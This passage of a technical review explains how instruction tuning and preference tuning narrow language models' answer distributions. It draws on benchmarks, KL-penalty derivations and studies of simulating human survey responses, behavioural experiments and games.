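SimBench tests stated distributions more broadly. Its datasets cover opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. A uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

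Hu and colleagues found that tuned models took the top 16 places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, which means its predictions had roughly 40% less error than a uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 followed, both at about 34.5. Letting the models reason more before answering made almost no difference, and Claude did slightly worse.

Tuning helped large models and often hurt small ones.

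| Model | Base score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on a test of Machiavellian attitudes, on belief in conspiracy theories and on how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training discourages models from representing views that an assistant should not hold. That could explain the first two results, though less obviously the one for jokes.

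Scores also fell when the prompt specified a demographic group. The drop was between 1.3 and 4.6 points for the top five models, and averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were. The researchers had selected questions on which groups differed, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

### The gain from tuning shrinks as people disagree more

The gain from tuning shrinks steadily as questions become more divisive, and on the most divisive ones base models do better, which the average scores don't show. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions into bins by normalized entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum for that number of options. They then averaged the gain from tuning in each bin across their 13 pairs of models.

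Tuning added up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain fell almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8.

On a yes-or-no question, a value of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The base models therefore had the advantage on any question more evenly divided than that, including many that pollsters care about.

The correlation describes averages within bins, and individual questions vary much more. Hu and colleagues could explain only 17% of the variation in error on single questions using the entropy, the dataset and the model together.

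A bigger difficulty is that only the tuned models stated percentages, so each comparison changes both the model and the method. Hu and colleagues had a good reason for this, because the tuned models did far worse when their answers were read from token probabilities, often scoring well below zero. But the base models score higher if both kinds of model use token probabilities, while the large tuned models score higher if each kind uses the method they judged best for it.

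Unlike SimBench, Grief-Albert and colleagues' estimation test includes base models that state percentages. The two larger tuned models were still slightly more accurate than their base versions on this test, so the change of method probably doesn't explain all of the tuned models' lead.

The same test offers some support for the crossover, though only from one group in one survey. The base models made better estimates than the tuned ones for very conservative people, whose answers were the most evenly spread of any group in the survey. This fits SimBench's results, and here both kinds of model used the same method.

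### Splitting the effect of tuning in two

Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of tuning from its harms using a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Their intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's predicted distribution.

They first estimated how much tuning changes that entropy, holding the dataset, the model family and the human entropy constant. It lowered normalized entropy by about 0.11. They then estimated how the score depends on the model's entropy, and found that a full unit of entropy was worth 15.60 points. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

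−0.11 × 15.60 ≈ −1.7 points.

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is −1.74. Everything else that came with tuning added 6.46 points, for a total effect of +4.72. Hu and colleagues interpret the 6.46 points as the benefit of following instructions and taking on a persona more reliably.

This interpretation is doubtful because the method also changed. The 6.46 includes any effect of the better method, and the analysis cannot separate that effect from the effect of better instruction-following.

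The −1.74 reflects how narrow the tuned models' stated percentages were. That narrowing is much milder than the one Jang's team observed when GPT-4o gave its answers one at a time, so a researcher who pools individual answers from a tuned model should expect to lose far more than 1.74 points.

The calculation also gives extra entropy the same value on every question, although the crossover implies that it helps where people disagree and hurts where they agree. The estimate is best read as a sign that tuning has two opposing effects of uncertain size.

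### Newer models

SimBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its top score of 40.8 is weak evidence of how well the best current models perform. There are some later results on the narrower question of whether a model can produce a distribution that it can describe.

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests with requested distributions on five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All five could write lists that matched the requested distribution to within a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.05. When they gave one answer per call, the TVD exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases.

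Some models did better than others. When asked to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the 70% answer every time, as GPT-4o had. GPT-5.4 gave it 77% of the time, which is close to correct. It also spread its "random" numbers from 1 to 100 much more widely, and the most common, 73, made up only 11% of them. But when the targets for three answers were 50%, 30% and 20%, it gave the same answer in 94.5% of calls. The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for at least one newer model, though that model is still unreliable.

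*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as economic games and a personality questionnaire. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 performed best overall. For most tasks, the researchers had a model predict one person's behaviour at a time and then pooled the predictions. General-purpose models came closer to the population's average than models trained specially on behavioural data, but they still underestimated how much people differ, as any method that makes one best guess per person tends to do.

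## Why does post-training narrow the range of answers?

GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split accurately and still give the same answer in all 200 calls, so a model that gives a narrow range of answers may still have information about disagreement. Something in post-training changes how the model turns that information into single replies. The best-developed explanation is that, mathematically, preference tuning can make a model almost certain to give one answer even when that answer's reward is only slightly higher. This can't be the whole explanation, because answers also narrow during instruction tuning, which uses no reward.

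### How a reward reshapes a distribution

RLHF pulls a model toward responses with high rewards and back toward the model it started from. For a single prompt, let y be a possible answer, and let

- p_base(y) be the probability of y before this training;
- p(y) be the probability of y afterwards;
- r(y) be the reward for y;
- β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

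Training looks for the probabilities p(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p_base(y) ).

Both sums run over all possible answers, and the logarithms are natural. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

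The maximum is the end point from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. In these symbols, it is the distribution p*:

p*(y) = p_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers. Substituting this into the formula for J and rearranging gives

J = β log Z − β × (KL divergence between p and p*).

Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when p equals p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and p* as the posterior.

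Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first has a reward of 1 and β is 1, its weight becomes 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, while the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.86 gives the first answer a probability of 0.73. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.25), the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to 0.98.

| Rewards | β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
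|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| 1, 1, 1 | any | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the last row, every answer receives the same reward, so every weight grows by the same factor. That factor cancels when we divide by the total, leaving the distribution unchanged. In the fourth row, the first two answers keep their original ratio of 5 to 3 because their weights also grow by the same factor. In this theory, preference tuning narrows the range of opinions only if some answers receive more reward than others.

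The difference in reward needn't be large. The odds between two answers change by a factor of e^(difference in reward / β), so at β = 0.1 a reward difference of 1.5 adds 15 nats to the gap in log-probability. Jang's team measured a gap of about that size in GPT-4o, though OpenAI hasn't published the rewards or the penalty it used.

### How a majority becomes a near-consensus

Post-training can make a model ignore disagreement among raters even when the reward model represents that disagreement perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, the language model maximizes its reward by giving the first response every time.

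When training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting distribution, the outcome depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

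Even β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only because the starting model gave both answers equally often. If the starting model already gave A 60% of the time, the same training would count the majority's preference twice and raise that share to 69%.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority preference by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the KL penalty, which rewards both varied output and output that had high probability under the starting model. The penalty's coefficient, β, multiplies both rewards, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from its starting point also lowers the reward for variety.

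The reward also applies to one response at a time, so a model isn't penalized for giving the same answer a hundred times. Jang and colleagues point out that repeating the best answer is then the optimal policy, and that an evaluation using one response per prompt can't detect the repetition.

### Does the KL penalty preserve variety or destroy it?

Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF keeps much of the original model's fluency and diversity because it penalizes the model for drifting from the original. Without this penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-reward text, even if the reward model were perfect and the training explored every possibility.

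*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It shows that with the weak penalties developers commonly use, p* itself usually has nearly all its probability in one place. In those cases, a model that narrows has optimized the objective correctly.

The two papers differ mostly in what they compare against. Training with a penalty preserves more variety than training without one, but a small β may preserve very little. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it.

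A formal guarantee against collapse can also be too weak to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. In the three-answer example, this is true at β = 0.05, but the second and third answers together come up about once in 500 million replies, which is too rare for a survey researcher to ever see them.

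Another common explanation is that RLHF measures KL divergence in the wrong direction. KL divergence isn't symmetric, because it averages over one of the two distributions, and the result depends on which. Consider a target of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a model that always gives the first answer:

- Forward KL averages over the target. It is infinite here, because the model gives zero probability to answers that the target contains. Minimizing it tends to make a model cover everything in the target, so researchers call it mass-covering.
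- Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers. It is only log 2, or 0.69, because the answers the model never gives don't enter the average. Minimizing it can leave a model on one peak of the target, so researchers call it mode-seeking.

Maximizing J means minimizing the reverse KL divergence from p*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this makes common reinforcement learning methods prone to collapse, and proposes approximating forward KL instead.

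GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition doesn't transfer well to penalized reinforcement learning. Both divergences reach their minimum of zero when the model matches the target exactly, so if the target is narrow, a model that minimizes either one is narrow too.

A forward-KL penalty changes the target, but the new target may also be narrow. In the three-answer example where only the first answer earns a reward, this penalty would give that answer a probability of 0.89 at β = 0.25, compared with 0.98 under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the probability under the forward-KL penalty would be 0.995.

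Their argument concerns the result training moves toward, but real training may stop well short of it. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the answers it produces, so a good but rare answer may never be rewarded. Mode-seeking could therefore still matter. But the direction of the divergence alone is a poor guide to which method loses more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an online textbook, uses the same distinction to explain why reinforcement learning causes a model to forget less of its earlier knowledge than supervised training does.

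GX-Chen and colleagues also mean something different by variety than a survey researcher would. They want all good answers to be about equally likely, so they raise the rewards of rare ones. That suits a search for new molecules, one of their test cases. In an opinion simulator, the same method would give a view held by 5% of people about the same weight as one held by 60%.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

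If equal rewards leave a distribution alone, something must make the rewards unequal even when no answer is better than another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychological research suggests people do. They call this typicality bias. As a measure of familiarity they use the base model's own log-probability, so that

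r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_base(y),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) Substituting this reward into the formula for p* gives

p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

When the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and tuning raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α/β is 2, the power is 3, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This is the same as sampling the base model at a temperature of one third. Opinion questions often have many equally good answers, and a slight preference for the familiar acts as a tiebreaker among them.

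Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each response is. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that the more probable response got the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance would predict. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another base model. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity raised a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

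In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues couldn't match the responses on quality, and well-written text may be both better and more probable. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four datasets, so not all of the bias comes from human psychology.

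The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in the formula, which takes the log-probability of the whole response, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average per token. For a response of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 in the formula. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, which would hardly narrow the range of answers. For a single-token answer, such as a survey letter, the exponent would be 6.7. The data are therefore much better evidence that a preference for familiar text exists than for any particular amount of narrowing. The responses in these datasets were also summaries and replies to requests, not answers to opinion polls.

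Typicality bias alone should leave a model's most common answer unchanged, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Opinion data can test this prediction. In Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison, tuning changed enough of the most common answers to move Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 from near the centre to about the position of strong Democrats. Something other than typicality bias must therefore have changed which answers were most common.

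Other preferences among raters could change the order of the answers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) suggest in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that tuning favours the cooperative, fair and socially appropriate responses that raters approve of. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, which would also change the order.

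Zhang and colleagues use their account to explain why a tuned model can describe a distribution that it doesn't reproduce. The most typical reply is the most popular answer when a prompt asks for one answer, but a plausible distribution when it asks for several answers with their probabilities. In their example, direct requests to name a US state produced "California" 95% of the time. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials closely matched the states' frequencies in a public training corpus.

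### Which stage does the narrowing?

If rewards were the only cause, a model would keep its variety through instruction tuning and lose it during preference tuning. Researchers can test this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, because their developers released a version from each stage. Jang's team measured how closely OLMo 2's answers matched five distributions stated in the prompt, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split. Zhang's team measured how much Tulu 3's poems differed in meaning when they began with the same line.

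| Stage | OLMo 2 7B: average TVD from the stated distributions | Tulu 3 70B: variety of poems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 45.4 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.321 | 20.8 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 10.8 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 | – |

Supervised tuning accounts for about 41% of OLMo 2's total increase in error, DPO for 44% and reinforcement learning for the remaining 15%. In Tulu 3, supervised tuning accounts for about 71% of the variety lost by the end of DPO. Typicality bias in preference data could explain the drop from 20.8 to 10.8 during DPO, but not the larger drop during supervised tuning.

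Each stage starts with the model the previous stage produced, so these shares don't measure what each method would do by itself. DPO's contribution might be quite different in a model that hadn't gone through supervised tuning.

The early online dispute about mode collapse was largely about RLHF, but Jang and colleagues also found a large effect in Mistral 7B, and public descriptions of its tuning mention supervised training but no RLHF. They compared base and tuned versions of three models on the same kind of task. The average TVD rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. At the 70/30 split, however, the tuned Llama had a lower TVD than its base version (0.02 compared with 0.15).

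Llama could already describe the distributions before tuning. When asked for lists of 20 answers, the base version had an average error of about 0.08, and the tuned version had one of about 0.06. Tuning made Llama slightly better at describing the distributions but much worse at answering one call at a time.

The damage to sampling seems specific to training a model to respond to instructions, rather than a result of further training of any kind. Jang's team tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which has the same base model as the tuned Qwen but was trained on trillions of additional tokens of code and other text instead of instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, so the extra training left its sampling intact.

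*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that the training stage that removes the most variety differs between model families. It also finds that mode collapse isn't inevitable, since some models' outputs are more varied than the target on some datasets.

### Turning the tuning update up and down

The comparisons of base and tuned models have the same weakness as Grief-Albert's test, because the two kinds of model received different prompts. Jang and colleagues showed the base models three worked examples and gave the tuned models a direct request in chat format. They then ran another experiment that kept the prompt the same.

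Tuning changes a model's parameters. The researchers subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's to get the tuning update, then added different fractions of that update to the base model. A fraction of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 extends the developer's update by a quarter. Every version received the base model's prompt with the three worked examples. The table shows each version's average TVD from the stated distributions.

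| Fraction of the update added | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to fully tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error rose almost steadily as the fraction increased, even though only the parameters changed. This answers much of the objection about prompt format, at least for this task. The tuned Qwen's error was 0.540 with the chat format and 0.459 with the base model's prompt, so about three-quarters of the gap between the base and tuned models remained when both used the same prompt. The format made almost no difference for OLMo 2 after supervised tuning (0.321 and 0.317).

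Error can rise without the range of answers narrowing, so the researchers also recorded the probability each model gave its most likely answer. A model that matched all five targets would average 0.46. Qwen's average rose from 0.59 without the update to 0.85 with the full update and 0.95 with 1.25 times the update, which is clear evidence of narrowing. OLMo 2's average rose from 0.40 to 0.48 and then 0.55. With the full update, OLMo 2 was close to the correct 0.46 even though its error had grown, so some of that error probably came from favouring the wrong answers, or from being too confident on some targets and not confident enough on others.

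The experiment shows that the tuning update causes the change, but it can't show which examples or part of the training were responsible. It also used small models and distributions stated in the prompt, rather than opinions that a model had to supply without being given them.

### How supervised tuning narrows answers without a reward

Supervised tuning minimizes forward KL, the mass-covering direction. Korbak and colleagues note that ordinary training on text minimizes the forward KL divergence from the training data, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves how severe the penalty for an omission is. If a kind of response makes up a share a of the examples and the model gives it a probability b, the divergence is at least

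a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Like the penalty in pretraining, this divergence grows without limit as b approaches zero. If 20% of the examples take a certain view and the model gives that view a probability of 1%, the divergence is at least 0.43. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01%, the divergence is at least 1.34.

The guarantee covers only what is in the examples. If a base model splits its answers 50/30/20 but the demonstrations split them 95/4/1, a model that learns the demonstrations perfectly will also answer 95/4/1. The narrowing comes from the demonstrations, not from a failure of the objective. Demonstrations written by a small group of people following the same guidelines, or generated by one or two language models, will be narrower than web text.

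The best evidence for this cause comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which tracks three versions of Olmo 3 7B built from the same base model. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after this supervised training and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both versions then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

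The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
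| *Diversity remaining* | *38* | *34* |

The Think model lost most of its diversity while learning from its two teacher models, and DPO then removed a little more. The Instruct model lost less diversity than Think during supervised tuning and more during DPO. RL-Zero, which had no supervised tuning, kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

Instruct's supervised stage started from the model that Think's supervised stage produced, so its −38 includes a recovery. Diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base level during that stage, so supervised tuning on broader examples made the model more varied. Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data. Instruct's examples also left out the worked reasoning, so the two sets differed in more than the number of sources.

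That difference in reasoning did not explain the narrowing. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore diversity on any group of tasks, though it often sharply reduced accuracy.

The reinforcement learning results also limit what the reward formula can explain. Korbak's argument predicts complete collapse when training has no KL penalty, but Think's diversity rose slightly during a reinforcement learning stage without one. The formula describes the end point of unlimited training, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* warns that its account of reinforcement learning as reverse-KL minimization holds only when training includes the penalty. The rewards in Think's reinforcement learning stage also depended on checkable results in areas such as mathematics and code, so they did little to favor one opinion over another.

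Some of the lost diversity was also undesirable, since a base model's responses differ partly because many are wrong. When the researchers compared only correct responses, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so this kind of check can't separate useful from useless variety in responses to them.

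On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity. But its responses still tended to contradict one another, as measured by a separate model trained to detect contradictions, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think was expressing different positions or was incoherent. Responses can disagree even when they are close in topic and phrasing, so a loss of diversity on this measure doesn't necessarily mean a loss of disagreement in a survey.

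Counting different words would have been even more misleading. On story prompts, the wording of Think's answers became more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while their meaning became less varied, falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

Narrow examples and unequal rewards can compound each other, because the KL penalty usually keeps a model close to its instruction-tuned version rather than to the base model. For example, if supervised tuning has already changed the base split of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and raters then favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, with α/β = 2 as before, the result is about 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Starting from the base model, the same bias would produce about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A stronger penalty would reduce the narrowing caused by the rewards, but it could not make the split more even than 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

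## Do the results extend to behaviour and to individual people?

Researchers would like to predict what people do in experiments, games and markets, as well as how they answer surveys. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran the largest comparison of base and tuned models on behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, on topics including memory, gambling, moral dilemmas and grammar.

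Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed in English and another if it didn't. Given the transcript up to each response, the model assigns a probability to what the person did next. Its score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, the same penalty that pretraining uses, so lower is better.

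### A consistent but very small gap

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their tuned counterparts. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

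These effects are very small; psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the base model beats a random score from the tuned model about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Some participants are much harder to predict than others, which probably widens the spread of both models' scores and makes d smaller. Even so, a researcher who switched to a base model because of these averages should expect only a slight improvement.

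The gap has grown in newer Qwen models. For the instruction-tuned versions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't mean each tuned model was worse than the last. The trend comes from only one developer's models.

The prompt format doesn't explain the result. In the main comparison, base and tuned models received the same plain transcripts, and the tuned models did even worse with their usual chat templates.

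The gap appeared in every type of experiment. It averaged 0.18 for language tasks, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games, according to the news site The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases of human reasoning that a base model may have picked up from human text.

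Some earlier work suggested the opposite. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) credited RLHF with bringing models closer to human behaviour, and three of its authors also worked on Psych-201. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen) drew a similar conclusion from language tasks, where the later study found the largest gap in favour of base models. But it compared only three versions of GPT-3, while the later study covered three model families and hundreds of experiments. Post-training can also improve prediction when the training data are records of behaviour, as with the model Centaur.

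### Is the tuned model only too confident?

Tuned models could score worse only because they put too much probability on one response. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that assigns 99% to A and 1% to B has an average penalty of 1.85, because the penalty is large whenever someone chooses B. If they had to name one response, both models would name A and be right 60% of the time.

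If tuning only made a model overconfident by sharpening its probabilities, its most likely response would stay the same and its accuracy would not fall. Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were consistently less accurate on the experiments with discrete choices, so tuning must also change which response is most likely. Overconfidence therefore can't be the only cause of the gap between base and tuned models, but the accuracy results don't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

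On opinion questions, the share may be large. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of eight models on OpinionQA. The version whose answers changed more with the persona was always a tuned one, and in six of the eight comparisons it matched people's answers less well. In the worst case, Qwen2.5, the more responsive version's average penalty was 1.41 nats higher, so it gave people's answers about a quarter as much probability. After the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities with a single temperature fitted to human answers, the extra penalty fell to 0.005 nats or less in all eight comparisons.

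That rescaling requires some human data, and it can't fix a model that gets the order of two groups wrong, because it never changes which group is more likely to give an answer. In a separate test, the tuned models got the direction of the difference between two groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. The base versions did about as badly, at 54% to 70%, and tuning made a significant difference only for Llama 3.1, which it improved. So a large change in a model's answers when it is given a persona doesn't show that the change is in the right direction.

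### Matching a population and predicting a person

A model can match a population's distribution of answers without any information about the individuals in it. If 60% of people answer "yes", a model that predicts "yes" for a random 60% of them reproduces the distribution exactly, but its prediction for each person is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Predicting "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time but gets the distribution badly wrong. To do well at both tasks, a model needs information that separates the people who answer "yes" from those who answer "no".

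Persona prompts are supposed to supply that information. To test them, Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus any available clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The interviews barely changed prediction for either base or tuned models, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02. They didn't help even in developmental experiments, where behaviour is known to change with age.

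The test may have hidden some of the persona's benefit because, by the middle of a session, the transcript already contains many of the person's own responses. These may predict the next response better than age or education does. A simulated survey respondent usually has no such record, so the persona could matter more in surveys.

Much richer personas also have limited effects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, thinking and economic preferences. The researchers then compared each person's responses with their copy's across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, such as whether they would share a particular article. The copies ran on GPT-4.1, a tuned model, and the study included no base models.

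Accuracy in this table is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their copy's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had copies that also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
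| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers in the full personas did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might predict 3 for both. Full personas might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off each time.

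Even 0.197 is a weak correlation, and the copies' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a copy's answers were also closer to what GPT-4.1 answered with no personal information than to what the real person answered. The copies' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error of a survey of about ten people.

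The results of a better-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), seem far more encouraging. The study simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists similar figures by type of input: 0.83 with the interview alone, 0.86 with survey answers added, and 0.74 with demographics only. For behaviour in economic games, the figure was only 0.66.

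Part of the contrast comes from what each study measured. The interview study calculated correlations across questions for one person, while Peng's team calculated them across people for one question. Almost everyone agrees with certain survey statements and rejects certain others, so a model's predictions will correlate well with any individual's answers even if it predicts only the typical answer to each question. Such a model can't predict which of two people is more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Peng's team also note that the interviews may have covered some of the same topics as the test questions, which is hard to check because the data aren't public.

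Persona prompts are weak partly because a demographic profile leaves out much of what shapes a person's opinions, and no model can recover that missing information from the profile. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hu and Collier in which persona attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgments of texts. It also cites Hwang and colleagues, who measured agreement between people with the same basic demographics at only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

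### Games with and without a history

The gap between base and tuned models is much larger in games where people react to one another over several rounds. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models, from 23 model families, on 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- in bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round;
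- in persuasion, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale;
- in negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange prices for one item;
- in repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose between two moves in each of 10 rounds.

The human players faced language models, but the researchers did not tell them so during the game. For each decision a player made, the researchers gave the model being tested the rules and everything that had happened up to that point, then recorded the probability it assigned to a choice such as accepting an offer. They counted the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions as the better predictor.

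| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round games, all rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

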